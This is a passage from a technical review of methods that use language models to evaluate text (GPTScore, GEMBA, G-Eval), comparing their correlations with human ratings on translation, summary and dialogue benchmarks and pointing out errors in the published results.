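Fu and colleagues tested dialogue on the FED dataset, which shares its name with the earlier metric. It contains 124 conversations, with human ratings of both single replies and whole conversations. Unlike the prompts for the other tests, these contain a question, such as whether the AI's responses are interesting, with the options "Yes" and "No", followed by the conversation and the answer "Yes". The score comes from the probability of "Yes", as in UniEval, instead of the probability of the reply, so GPTScore covers two rather different methods.Scoring "Yes" removes the length problem because the scored text is always the same.

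The questions were rough. The one for specificity asks whether the responses are "generic or specific to the conversation", and "Yes" doesn't answer that. Even so, one model did very well. These are the average Spearman correlations, with DynaEval, a metric trained on dialogue, for comparison:

| Metric | Whole conversations | Single replies |
|---|---|---|
| FED | 0.204 | 0.119 |
| DynaEval | 0.398 | 0.256 |
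| GPTScore, text-ada-001 (350 million parameters) | 0.253 | 0.161 |
| GPTScore, text-curie-001 (6.7 billion) | 0.286 | 0.254 |
| GPTScore, text-davinci-001 (175 billion) | 0.543 | 0.383 |
| GPTScore, text-davinci-003 (175 billion) | 0.135 | 0.328 |

The strange result is in the last row. OpenAI had tuned text-davinci-003 on human feedback, and it was better than its predecessor at following instructions, yet its correlation for whole conversations was 0.41 lower. For single replies the gap was only 0.055. (The first version of the paper has these two gaps the wrong way round in its text, but its table is clear.)

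Fu and colleagues conclude that the feedback-tuned model, text-davinci-003, is worse in most settings and call for more research into why, but their other results are more mixed. On summaries, it was significantly better than text-davinci-001. In translation without examples, its correlation for fluency was 0.21, compared with 0.09 for the older model. So feedback tuning doesn't generally ruin likelihood scores. A commercial model's successor may also differ from it in ways unrelated to feedback.

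What could have gone wrong with whole conversations? Feedback tuning often makes a model's probabilities more extreme, but this alone wouldn't lower a Spearman correlation, which depends only on how the scores rank the conversations. The ranking itself must have changed. One possible reason is that GPTScore uses the raw probability of "Yes", while UniEval divides it by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". Suppose the model's probabilities for the two conversations are:

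| Conversation | "Yes" | "No" | Any other start to the answer | UniEval's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.50 |

The model gives "Yes" a much higher probability than "No" for the first conversation and similar probabilities to both for the second, but the raw probability of "Yes" is higher for the second. Tuning a model to answer in a particular style, such as starting with "(a)", could easily cause this kind of error. This is a guess, but it would be simple to check on any model that gives access to its probabilities.

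The wording of the question also mattered a lot. With text-curie-001, asking whether a reply was interesting gave a correlation of 0.31 with human ratings of interest. Asking whether it was interesting, specific and engaging gave 0.49, and a question with five qualities gave 0.51, slightly above the 0.50 that text-davinci-001 achieved with the simple question. Fu and colleagues present this as a way to improve the score. However, they chose which qualities to add based on how human ratings of those qualities correlated with ratings of interest, which a developer without human ratings couldn't do. It's a little worrying that the best way to measure one criterion was to ask about several others too. People's ratings of these qualities overlap, so a general impression of quality may be enough to predict most of them.

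### Is better text more probable?

Outside dialogue, the method relies on a model giving higher probabilities to better text. This is plausible for grammar, since a sentence that ends in "camera camera camera" is both bad and improbable. But in at least two common cases, a higher probability doesn't indicate better text.

The first is bland text, such as "I don't know", which is a likely reply to almost any question but rarely a good one. BARTScore, which does score the words of the reply, had average correlations between −0.14 and 0.06 for whole conversations on FED. These low correlations are consistent with this problem, but BARTScore's underlying model was also a poor match for dialogue, with two of the three variants further trained on news summaries.

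GPTScore can also penalize text that is correct but unusual. A correct legal term with a probability of 0.001 adds −6.9 to the sum of log probabilities, as much as ten ordinary tokens with a probability of 0.5 each. A translation that uses the exact word may therefore score lower than one that uses a vague but common word. Including the source in the prompt helps, because a rare name becomes likely once it has appeared in the article. But this also gives high scores to copied sentences, which was already a problem with BARTScore.

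Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, tested the assumption more broadly, on eight datasets of human-rated summaries, conversations, stories and solutions to reasoning problems. They prompted a model for a score from 1 to 5, with varying amounts of instruction, and compared this with using the same kind of model to compute the text's perplexity given only the task. Perplexity is $e$ to the power of minus the mean log probability, so lower perplexity means more probable text. The two texts in the length example have perplexities of about 1.84 and 1.67.

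For criteria about the writing itself, such as fluency and readability, perplexity had an average Pearson correlation of 0.51 with the human ratings, compared with 0.44 for prompting. Perplexity involves no instructions, so this doesn't test GPTScore directly, but it suggests that a text's probability, even without an instruction, is informative about how well it reads.

The margin looks fragile, though. On harmlessness, one of the seven criteria of this kind that the paper lists separately, perplexity had a correlation of exactly 1.000 with human ratings. That almost certainly means there were very few examples, since any two points lie on a straight line. Without harmlessness, the other six correlations average 0.47 for perplexity and 0.45 for a prompt that names the criterion. Most of the remaining margin comes from readability, where perplexity reached 0.73 and the prompt 0.33. On naturalness,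 the prompt did much better, with 0.46 against 0.27 for perplexity.

Perplexity did badly where the judge had to check the content. For groundedness, or whether a conversational reply uses the supplied facts, perplexity from four open models had correlations of 0.01 to 0.11. GPT-4 Turbo, prompted for a score, reached 0.32 to 0.37 depending on the instructions.

Averaged over all the datasets, a larger model also helped prompting but not perplexity:

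| Model | Perplexity | Prompt with full scoring guide |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.288 | 0.352 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.295 | 0.367 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | not reported | 0.469 |

This agrees with the small FLAN-T5's good results on summaries. If the pattern holds, better models improve likelihood scoring much less than they improve the grades a model gives when asked, and models have improved enormously since 2023. The exception is GPTScore's own dialogue test, where increasing the model from 6.7 to 175 billion parameters nearly doubled the correlation for whole conversations, but in that test the model was answering a question about the text.

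The missing figure for GPT-4 Turbo points to a practical limit of likelihood scoring, which needs the probabilities of words that the user supplies. The companies that sell access to the strongest models often don't provide these. Open models allow this scoring, with some care. The documentation for Inspect, a testing tool from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), recommends sending the raw text without the hidden markers that normally separate the turns of a chat, because they would distort the probabilities.

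### A likelihood score in the 2025 translation contest

UvA-MT, an entry in the 2025 WMT contest, used a modern likelihood score and competed against judges that state a grade. According to Lavie and colleagues, it used the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google. The UvA-MT team adjusted the model without human ratings to make its probabilities better reflect translation quality, then scored each translation by the average likelihood of its tokens.

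At the system level, UvA-MT had a soft pairwise accuracy of 0.466 across the 14 language pairs with references, the lowest of the primary entries. The organisers' control program, which takes only the source as input and so can't distinguish between translations of the same sentence, scored 0.509. GPT-4.1, which the organisers simply prompted for a score, reached 0.849.

UvA-MT's developers had a conflict of interest because they also entered the same model in the translation contest, so it was grading its own translations. That can explain only a small part of the result, because with about 20 translation systems per language pair, any one system appears in only 19 of the 190 pairs of systems. A preference for translations by similar models could bias the result more. The organisers also recalculated the results on a selection of systems because they were concerned that some of the translations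 had been tuned to automatic metrics. Most learned metrics improved, but UvA-MT fell to 0.374.

It did better on single segments, with a tie-calibrated accuracy of 0.464, which was below most of the primary entries but above 11 of the 12 general models that the organisers prompted for a score. So the probabilities contained some information about which translation of a passage was better, but averaging them over a whole test set ranked the systems misleadingly. One would expect this if the model consistently assigns higher probabilities to certain styles of translation, because a consistent bias doesn't cancel out in an average as random errors do. The contest was also hard for a model of this size because it included long passages and languages such as Bhojpuri and Icelandic. A model that writes a language poorly is unlikely to assign sensible probabilities to good text in it.

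## GEMBA: asking a model to score a translation

Later in February 2023, Microsoft researchers Kocmi and Federmann took a more direct approach than GPTScore by asking a language model to grade a translation and using the number it wrote. Their method, GEMBA (GPT Estimation Metric Based Assessment), doesn't need the probabilities that GPTScore depends on, so it also works with models whose owners keep them private. Recent GPT models could translate well between widely used languages without special training, and Kocmi and Federmann reasoned that a model that can translate may also be able to tell a good translation from a bad one. In May they added results for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March.

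### The four prompts

GEMBA sends the model one segment at a time, with no example ratings and none of the surrounding text. The main prompt begins with the names of the two languages and an instruction to score the translation from 0 to 100, where 0 means "no meaning preserved" and 100 means "perfect meaning and grammar". The labelled source, human reference and translation follow, and the prompt ends with "Score:" for the model to complete. For reference-free scoring, the program leaves out the reference and the words that mention it.

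Kocmi and Federmann thought that scoring might be an unnatural task for a language model, so they also tried two prompts that work more like a customer review. This gave four prompts in total:

| Prompt | Reply requested | Guidance in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Direct assessment | a number from 0 to 100 | describes the two ends of the scale |
| Scalar quality | a number from 0 to 100 | also describes two levels in between |
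| Stars | one to five stars | describes each number of stars |
| Classes | one of five labels, such as "Most meaning preserved, minor issues" | the labels themselves |

Each of the four prompts has a version with a reference and one without, which makes eight set-ups per model. The program converts the class labels to numbers from 0 to 4. A system's score is the average of its segment scores. All four prompts combine meaning and grammar in one grade, so how much a grammar mistake matters compared with a lost detail depends on the model.

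Models asked for a score did not always reply with just a score. ChatGPT often gave a number followed by an explanation, so the program kept only the first number. Answers to the stars prompt included "two", "2 stars" and "★★", and a few were in Chinese characters. If a reply contained no valid score, the program raised the temperature step by step and kept the first valid answer. Retrying this way adds some randomness, but it was rarely necessary with capable models. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 gave no invalid replies to the main prompt in 106,758 requests, and 53 to its reference-free version. Curie, a much smaller GPT-3 model, gave 95,131 invalid replies to the reference-free scalar quality prompt.

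### Results on the 2022 contest data

The test used data from the 2022 WMT metrics contest, which covers English to German, English to Russian and Chinese to English. The data contains 54 sets of translations, a few of them by people, and 106,758 segments in total. According to Freitag and colleagues, experts gave MQM ratings to all 1,875 Chinese-English segments but only 1,315 of the 2,037 in each of the other two directions, and they skipped some systems.

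These are the system-level results for the main prompt, with some of the contest's own metrics for comparison:

| Metric | Uses a reference | Pairwise accuracy | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEMBA, GPT-4 | yes | 89.8% | 246 |
| GEMBA, text-davinci-003 | yes | 88.0% | 241 |
| GEMBA, GPT-4 | no | 87.6% | 240 |
| GEMBA, text-davinci-003 | no | 86.1% | 236 |
| MetricX XXL | yes | 85.0% | 233 |
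| COMET-22 | yes | 83.9% | 230 |
| COMETKiwi | no | 78.8% | 216 |
| BLEU | yes | 70.8% | 194 |

The February version had only the text-davinci-003 results, but its title already called large language models "state-of-the-art evaluators". Those results led MetricX XXL by 8 pairs with a reference and 3 without. With GPT-4, the leads grew to 13 and 7. The reference-free result was perhaps more surprising, because COMETKiwi, the contest's best reference-free metric, was far behind. MetricX XXL and COMET-22 were also trained on many thousands of human ratings, while GEMBA's prompts contained none.

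The last column is calculated from the percentages, which all fit a total of 274 system pairs. Deutsch and colleagues give 13 to 15 systems per language pair for this data, and groups of 13, 14 and 15 systems contain 78, 91 and 105 pairs, which add up to 274. The contest's table of expert ratings lists 14, 14 and 15 machine systems, which would make 287 pairs. But no whole number of pairs out of 287 rounds to 89.8%, so the official calculation probably left one system out.

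### How much a lead of 13 pairs means

The lead is less secure than it looks, partly because the pairs overlap. In a group of 14 systems, each system belongs to 13 pairs, so a metric that wrongly ranks one of the best systems near the bottom can get ten or more pairs wrong.

Many systems also had nearly equal scores. Two of the English-German systems had average penalties of 1.04 and 1.05 points per segment. In about 30 pairs across the three language directions, the gap was at most 0.1 points, or one minor error in every ten segments. Other raters might well have ranked some of these pairs in the opposite order. Luck on these pairs could explain part of GEMBA's lead, though probably not all of it.

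Freitag and colleagues had already noticed that pairwise accuracy can't separate metrics well with so few systems. In the previous year's contest, it had left eight metrics, including the overlap metric chrF, statistically tied for first place. For 2022, they gave pairwise accuracy a quarter of the weight in the overall ranking and divided the rest among 200 other tests.

The result also depends on which version of MetricX is used for comparison. MetricX XXL was its developers' main entry, but two other versions in the same contest reached 86.5%, or 237 pairs. Against those, GPT-4's lead shrinks to 9 pairs with a reference and 3 without, and text-davinci-003 without a reference falls one pair behind.

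The contest data may also have been harder for learned metrics than for GEMBA. The organisers had added some systems that generate many candidate translations and keep the one that a particular metric scores best against the others. Five of the rated systems used BLEURT or COMET for this, and they appear in roughly a fifth of all the pairs. A learned metric trained on similar ratings probably misses some of the same errors as BLEURT and COMET, so it may overrate these translations. No translations had been selected using GPT-4's scores. If this explains part of GEMBA's lead, that part is still a real advantage, since developers do tune their systems to popular metrics. But it might disappear once they started tuning to LLM judges.

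However, the result doesn't depend on a lucky choice of prompt. GPT-4's accuracy was between 87.6% and 91.2% in all eight set-ups, so even the worst beat every version of MetricX. The eight results aren't independent, because they come from the same model and the same translations, but they are good evidence that GPT-4 ranked systems at least as well as the best trained metrics of 2022. The evidence that it ranked them better is weaker. GPT-4 ranked 52 more pairs of systems correctly than BLEU did, a gap too large for any of these doubts to explain.

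Learned metrics have since caught up. On data from the 2024 contest, *Remedy-R* (2025) reports a soft pairwise accuracy of 84.6% for GEMBA-ESA, a later version that also uses GPT-4, and 85.6% for that year's MetricX.

### Which models could do it

GEMBA worked only with the most capable models of its time. In Kocmi and Federmann's full results, the pairwise accuracies in percent were:

| Model | Main prompt, with reference | Main prompt, without | Lowest of eight set-ups | Highest of eight set-ups |
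|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babbage (GPT-3) | 39.1 | 55.8 | 35.0 | 58.4 |
| Curie (GPT-3) | 54.4 | 51.8 | 37.2 | 61.7 |
| text-davinci-002 (GPT-3.5) | 85.8 | 83.9 | 78.1 | 88.3 |
| text-davinci-003 (GPT-3.5) | 88.0 | 86.1 | 78.8 | 88.0 |
| ChatGPT, early version | 81.0 | 82.1 | 81.0 | 87.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86.5 | 86.9 | 62.0 | 89.4 |
| GPT-4 | 89.8 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 91.2 |

Two even weaker models, GPT-2 and Ada, couldn't produce usable answers. Ada sometimes continued the scale instead of applying it, with 2 for "excellent meaning", 3 for "very good meaning" and so on. It also replied, "This sentence does not have a score." Babbage and Curie usually answered the main prompt with a number in the right range, but these were hardly better than random guesses.

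On the main prompt, text-davinci-002 scored about 30 percentage points higher than Curie. It was larger and had been trained differently, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered more. Testing OpenAI's text-davinci-001, a GPT-3 model of the largest size, would have helped separate the two, but it wasn't included. GPTScore had got some useful information from Curie in its dialogue test by reading the probability of "Yes". A weak model's probabilities may therefore be informative even when it can't write a sensible grade, although judging a chatbot's replies is a different task from judging translations.

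The feedback-tuned text-davinci-003 did badly when GPTScore used the model's probabilities to rate whole conversations, but it was the best model in the February version of GEMBA, where it wrote out the score. This roughly fits the idea that feedback tuning makes a model better at answering questions but makes its raw probabilities harder to use.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's results depended heavily on the prompt. The model reached 89.4% with the stars prompt and a reference, but only 62.0% with the classes prompt and no reference. In the second case, its scores for single segments had almost no relation to the experts' ratings, though GPT-4 reached 91.2% with the same prompt. A developer who tried only that prompt on GPT-3.5 Turbo would have concluded that the model couldn't judge translations.

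Kocmi and Federmann recommended the main prompt, which gives the model the fewest constraints, and it was the best for text-davinci-003. But text-davinci-002 and GPT-3.5 Turbo did best with the stars prompt, and the early ChatGPT did best with the classes prompt. With GPT-4, stars with a reference and classes without one tied for first place, 4 pairs ahead of the main prompt. That difference is too small to establish which prompt is best for GPT-4, but the ranking of prompts does differ between models.

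How much the reference helped also depended on the model. It helped text-davinci-003 with every prompt, by 5 to 18 pairs. GPT-4 gained 6 pairs with two of the prompts, but lost 1 with scalar quality and 6 with classes. A model that understands both languages well may gain little from a reference, and the reference can mislead it if a good translation is worded differently.

### Scores for single translations

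GEMBA did less well at the segment level. These are the Kendall correlations with the expert ratings, which the contest's official program computed over all the rated segments in each language direction:

| Metric | English-German | English-Russian | Chinese-English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEMBA, text-davinci-003, with reference | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| GEMBA, text-davinci-003, without | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
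| GEMBA, GPT-4, with reference | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| GEMBA, GPT-4, without | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| MetricX XXL | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| BLEU | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

In February, Kocmi and Federmann advised against using GEMBA to score single segments. GPT-4 narrowed the gap considerably, and with the scalar quality prompt it reached 0.43 for English to Russian, slightly above MetricX XXL.

Part of the problem was that the models kept repeating the same few scores. When text-davinci-003 was given a reference translation, its scores on the main prompt were all multiples of five, and almost 80% of them were 80, 90 or 95. Without a reference, 79.9% of its scores were 95.

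A model that gives most translations a 95 can still rank systems, because the average reflects how many segments score lower. Suppose two systems each translate 2,000 segments. The model gives 80 to 5% of the first system's segments and 10% of the second's, and 95 to the rest. The averages are 94.25 and 93.5. The difference is less than one point, but it is a reliable signal because it comes from 100 extra segments that the model marked down. For any single segment, however, both systems will probably have a 95, so the score doesn't help to choose between them.

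Deutsch and colleagues found that, when comparing translations of the same source, GPT-4 gave the same score to 47% of pairs for Chinese to English, 60% for English to Russian and 70% for English to German. MetricX tied fewer than 1%. GEMBA's ranking therefore depended heavily on how the test treated ties. For English to German, GPT-4 ranked first of 18 metrics under one version of Kendall's tau and fifteenth under another. Under Deutsch and colleagues' own measure, tie-calibrated accuracy, it ranked sixth with 57.3%, compared with 60.5% for MetricX. A dummy metric that called every pair a tie scored 53.4%.

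In that calculation, GPT-3.5's accuracy was highest when the program treated any two English-German scores within 15 points of each other as equal. A translation that scored 95 was therefore not reliably better than one that scored 80.

### Could the models have seen the test?

A language model trained on the contest's data might recognise the reference translations or even the experts' ratings, in which case its results would be weak evidence of how well it scores new translations. Kocmi and Federmann couldn't rule this out, because OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, but they thought it unlikely. OpenAI said its training data ended in September 2021, and the contest's test set dates from the second half of 2022. WMT released the test set in December 2022, and Kocmi and Federmann already had good results with text-davinci-002 in early February 2023. The files also need some processing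 before they can be used as training text.

The argument from dates is good for the text-davinci models. It is somewhat weaker for GPT-4, which came out three months after the data, because the argument then relies entirely on the company's description of its own training. By October 2023, Kocmi and Federmann (2023) took a stricter view in *GEMBA-MQM*, advising readers to treat any published test data as possibly part of GPT-4's training. Results on new data are better evidence than an argument from dates, and their new method had the highest pairwise accuracy on the 2023 contest's test set, which no participant had seen. This supports the original GEMBA only indirectly, because the new method prompts the model to mark errors instead of giving a score.

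### Closed models and open ones

A second problem raised in the same paper is that a company can change or withdraw a model at any time, so a GEMBA score is valid only for the time when it was collected. A researcher who reports that a new system scores 91 and an old one 89 needs both scores from the same version of the judge, and may be unable to repeat the comparison a year later. BLEU and published versions of COMET don't have this problem. Kocmi and Federmann therefore urged caution about using GPT-based scores as evidence in academic papers, and called for more work with models anyone can download.

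The first open models did much worse with GEMBA's main prompt. Lu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models*, ran it on the same 2022 data. With a reference, two open models, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and Mixtral, reached 74.1% and 69.7% respectively. That is about as good as BLEU and far below GPT-3.5 Turbo's 86.5%. Both open models rose to 84% or more when the prompt had them list the errors first, so their low scores weren't simply due to an inability to judge translations.

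Qian, Sindhujan and colleagues (2024), in *What do Large Language Models Need for Machine Translation Evaluation?*, tested the main prompt on six open models, most with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and eight language pairs. The pairs included Nepali, Sinhala and Marathi, which helped test Kocmi and Federmann's expectation that GEMBA would do worse in languages with little training text. The best model was one of the smallest, OpenChat 3.5. Its scores for Estonian to English had a Spearman correlation of 0.70 with human ratings, the same as COMET's. For English to German, the correlation was 0.28, compared with 0.36 for COMET. Metrics trained on ratings for the specific language pair did better still in almost every case. The two Llama 2 models often gave no score at all, and Qian and colleagues excluded those segments, which may overstate the models' performance if they tended to fail on the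 harder ones.

Their experiment also tested which texts the model needs. For Estonian to English, OpenChat's correlation was 0.54 with only the source and the translation, 0.58 with only the reference and the translation, and 0.70 with all three. But these references were unusual because people had made them by correcting the machine translation, so any difference between the two texts pointed almost directly to an error. Independently written references, like those in the WMT contest, help the model much less.

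## G-Eval: giving the model criteria, steps and a form to fill in

GEMBA asked for one grade that mixed meaning with grammar, but summaries and chatbot replies usually need a separate score for each criterion. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, March 2023) proposed a method for this. Like GEMBA, G-Eval has a language model write a score, but it gives the model much fuller instructions, some of which the model writes itself, and turns the answer into a score that can fall between whole numbers.

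### The five parts of the prompt

G-Eval scores one text on one criterion at a time. To score the coherence of a news summary, the program assembles a prompt from these parts:

| Part | Who writes it | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Task introduction | the developer | The model will get a summary of a news article and must rate it on one metric |
| Criterion | the developer | Coherence, from 1 to 5, with a short definition |
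| Evaluation steps | the model | Find the article's main points, check whether the summary presents them clearly and in order, assign a score |
| Texts | the program | The article and the summary |
| Form | the developer | "Evaluation Form (scores ONLY)", then "Coherence:" for the model to complete |

The model writes the steps before it scores anything. The developer gives it the task introduction, the criterion and then the heading "Evaluation Steps:", and the model continues with a numbered list. The program then puts this list into the prompt for every summary.

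Liu and colleagues call the list an automatic chain of thought, which is slightly misleading. Chain of thought usually means that a model reasons in writing about a particular problem before answering it. G-Eval's model writes its steps before seeing any summary and uses the same steps for good and bad summaries, much like a marking guide.

These lists should be checked before use. For example, the steps for judging whether a chatbot's reply is engaging end with a request for a brief explanation, but the form just below them allows only a score.

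### Weighting the possible scores

As with GEMBA, Liu and colleagues found that many texts got the same score. One number tends to dominate, such as 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, and models usually write whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals.

G-Eval's solution is to use the probability of every possible score instead of only the score the model writes. If the possible scores are $s_1$ to $s_n$ and the model gives them probabilities $p(s_1)$ to $p(s_n)$, then

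$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i) \times s_i$$

Suppose the model assigns these probabilities for two summaries:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First summary | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0 | 2.70 |
| Second summary | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 3.35 |

For the first summary, the sum is 0.05 × 1 + 0.35 × 2 + 0.45 × 3 + 0.15 × 4 = 2.70. The most likely score is 3 for both summaries, so a program that kept only that score would rate them equally. The weighted scores show that the model's probabilities lean towards 2 for the first summary and towards 4 for the second. *TrustJudge* (2025) makes the general argument that keeping only the most likely score discards information, because many different distributions have the same most likely score.

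GPTScore also uses probabilities, but of the words in the summary. G-Eval uses the probabilities of five possible grades, so a long summary or a rare word doesn't automatically lower the score.

OpenAI did not give users GPT-4's token probabilities at the time, so Liu and colleagues estimated them by sampling 20 replies at temperature 1, which amounts to averaging the 20 scores. This adds some noise. With 20 replies each, the averages for the two summaries above would almost always be in the right order. But if the true weighted scores differed by only 0.1, with a similar spread, the order would be wrong about three times in ten. Sampling is also expensive, since scoring SummEval's 1,600 summaries once on four criteria takes 128,000 replies.

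### Results on summaries

These are the Spearman correlations with the experts' ratings on SummEval, computed across the summaries of each article and then averaged:

| Metric | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Printed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.167 | 0.160 | 0.115 | 0.326 | 0.192 |
| GPTScore, text-davinci-003 | 0.434 | 0.449 | 0.403 | 0.381 | 0.417 |
| UniEval | 0.575 | 0.446 | 0.449 | 0.426 | 0.474 |
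| G-Eval, text-davinci-003 | 0.440 | 0.386 | 0.424 | 0.385 | 0.401 |
| G-Eval, GPT-4 | 0.582 | 0.507 | 0.506 | 0.547 | 0.514 |

G-Eval with GPT-4 gave scores that were closer to the experts' than those of any earlier metric in the comparison. Its biggest lead over UniEval, the trained metric that answers yes-or-no questions, was on relevance, while the two were nearly equal on coherence.

People usually quote the average correlation of 0.514, but the four correlations listed beside it average 0.536. This is partly because the May 2023 preprint by Liu and colleagues gave a fluency correlation of 0.455, which the published version raised to 0.506 without changing the average. The mistake makes G-Eval look slightly worse than it was, so correcting it would not weaken the main result.

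The fluency figure has other problems. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, recalculated the correlations from the GPT-4 replies that Liu and colleagues had released, and could not reproduce the G-Eval paper's numbers. They also found that the fluency prompt used a scale from 1 to 3, while the human raters had used 1 to 5 and a rather different definition of fluency. The released fluency scores came from a prompt without the generated steps. Chiang and Lee's Kendall correlation for fluency was 0.457, well above the preprint's 0.378 but close to the 0.455 in the version that Liu and colleagues published that December.

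The second test, QAGS, contains two sets of news summaries with human ratings of factual consistency. G-Eval with GPT-4 had an average Spearman correlation of 0.611 with those ratings, compared with 0.575 for UniEval. On the longer summaries it was barely ahead of BARTScore, at 0.685 against 0.680. On the highly condensed ones, where likelihood scores had done poorly, it had a correlation of 0.537, compared with 0.488 for UniEval and 0.159 for BARTScore. G-Eval with text-davinci-003 averaged only 0.461 over the two sets.

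The prompt that Liu and colleagues print for this kind of test contains a question about whether the summary has a factual inconsistency, followed by space for an answer. It has no evaluation steps or five-point scale. The QAGS result is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 could answer that question, but it isn't evidence for the rest of the method.

GPT-4 may also have seen the ratings during training. The argument from dates that Kocmi and Federmann made for GEMBA doesn't work here, because all three of G-Eval's test collections came out in 2020, well before GPT-4's training data ended. Nobody has shown that GPT-4 memorised the ratings, but results on newer data would have been more convincing.

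### A mistaken gap in the dialogue results

The third test used Topical-Chat, with 360 rated replies to 60 conversations. The table by Liu and colleagues gives an average of 0.588 for GPT-4 and 0.417 for UniEval, but almost all of the difference seems to come from an error in the table.

The table lists Spearman and Kendall correlations according to its caption, but Pearson and Spearman according to the column headings and the text. The headings and text are correct, because the rows for the older metrics match the Pearson and Spearman figures that Zhong and colleagues had published the year before. The exception is the UniEval row, which gives a Spearman correlation of 0.417, while Zhong and colleagues reported 0.577.

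In the UniEval row, the second number is roughly three quarters of the first for every criterion. That is about what one would expect if the numbers were Spearman and Kendall correlations, so somebody probably copied a row of the wrong statistics into the table. With the Spearman correlations from UniEval's own paper, the comparison is much closer:

| Metric | Naturalness | Coherence | Engagingness | Groundedness | Average |
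|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniEval | 0.514 | 0.613 | 0.605 | 0.575 | 0.577 |
| G-Eval, text-davinci-003 | 0.539 | 0.544 | 0.691 | 0.567 | 0.585 |
| G-Eval, GPT-4 | 0.565 | 0.605 | 0.631 | 0.551 | 0.588 |

G-Eval with GPT-4 was ahead on two criteria and UniEval on the other two. A difference of 0.011 in the average means very little with 360 replies. The result is still respectable for G-Eval, because it needed only written instructions, while UniEval was trained on examples built for exactly these criteria.

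The older text-davinci-003 did as well as GPT-4 here. Liu and colleagues conclude that the test is relatively easy for G-Eval, but correlations below 0.6 make that hard to believe. Both models may instead have run into the same limit, such as noise in the human ratings.

### Where the improvement came from

Liu and colleagues also ran GPT-4 on SummEval with parts of the method removed. Because of the error in the averages, the last column gives the mean of the four published correlations:

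| Version | Printed average | Recalculated average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, full method | 0.514 | 0.536 |
| GPT-4, no weighting | 0.502 | 0.519 |
| GPT-4, no generated steps | 0.500 | 0.520 |
| GPT-4, only asked for a score from 1 to 5 | 0.479 | 0.465 |
| text-davinci-003, full method | 0.401 | 0.409 |
| text-davinci-003, no weighting | 0.346 | 0.347 |

G-Eval's two new ideas, the weighting and the generated steps, each raised correlation with human ratings by less than 0.02 with GPT-4. Replacing GPT-4 with text-davinci-003 lowered it by more than 0.11 and left the full method below UniEval. Asking GPT-4 for a score without defining the criterion did about as well as UniEval. So most of the improvement over earlier metrics came from a better model.

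Describing the task and the criterion helped more than either new idea, raising the recalculated average from 0.465 to 0.520 before the steps were added. Consistency improved most, from 0.42 to 0.49, perhaps because the word is ambiguous until the prompt defines it as factual agreement with the article. Instructions had helped GPTScore much less on the same dataset, so they may help a model that answers a question more than one that only predicts the text.

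When both methods ran on text-davinci-003, GPTScore averaged 0.417 and G-Eval about 0.41. G-Eval was slightly better on three criteria and clearly worse on consistency. Asking the model for a grade instead of computing a likelihood made almost no difference on average, but it had the advantage of also working with GPT-4.

Weighting helped the weaker model more, by about 0.06. The two models aren't quite comparable, because GPT-4's probabilities were estimated from samples, while text-davinci-003 supplied its actual probabilities.

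### Why weighting lowered Kendall's tau

Weighting G-Eval's scores by token probability lowered GPT-4's average Kendall correlation on SummEval from 0.446 to 0.418, although it raised the Spearman correlation. Liu and colleagues attribute the higher Kendall figure without weighting to ties among the unweighted scores.

The arithmetic supports them. Say people rank 15 summaries with no ties, and a judge gives five of them a 3, five a 4 and five a 5. There are 105 pairs, of which the judge ties 30. Suppose it gets 55 of the other 75 right and 20 wrong. Under $\tau_b$, which standard software usually computes, the result is

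$$\tau_b = \frac{55 - 20}{\sqrt{105 \times 75}} = 0.39$$

Now suppose the judge breaks its 30 ties by tossing a coin, and gets 15 right and 15 wrong. The coin tosses neither add nor remove information, but the correlation falls from 0.39 to 35/105, or 0.33. To get back to 0.39, the judge would have to order about 61% of the tied pairs correctly. Weighted scores that ordered 55% of them correctly would add useful information but still lower the correlation.

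Spearman correlation has the same bias to a smaller degree. In this example, leaving the ties in place instead of breaking them at random raises $\tau_b$ by 18% and the Spearman correlation by only 6%. A modest improvement in ordering close pairs can therefore raise the Spearman correlation while lowering $\tau_b$. A developer who has to choose between two summaries is better off with a slightly informative tie-break than with no answer, so the drop in Kendall's tau isn't a good reason to avoid weighting.

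### Steps or reasons

Chiang and Lee suspected that the generated steps helped less than the G-Eval paper implied, since the correlations with and without them often differed by under 0.02. They tested this on a cheaper model, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and kept G-Eval's practice of averaging 20 replies. They also tried different endings for the prompt. One replaced the "scores ONLY" form with an ordinary question, such as how coherent the summary is on a scale from 1 to 5. Two others asked for reasons, one after the score and one before it.

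These are the Pearson correlations on SummEval. Chiang and Lee pooled all 1,600 summaries, so the figures aren't comparable with the Spearman correlations above:

| Prompt | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated steps, score only | 0.450 | 0.370 | 0.319 | 0.403 |
| No steps, score only | 0.344 | 0.328 | 0.361 | 0.353 |
| No steps, open question | 0.460 | 0.476 | 0.477 | 0.324 |
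| No steps, score then explanation | 0.557 | 0.473 | 0.451 | 0.509 |
| No steps, analysis then score | 0.635 | 0.537 | 0.479 | 0.444 |

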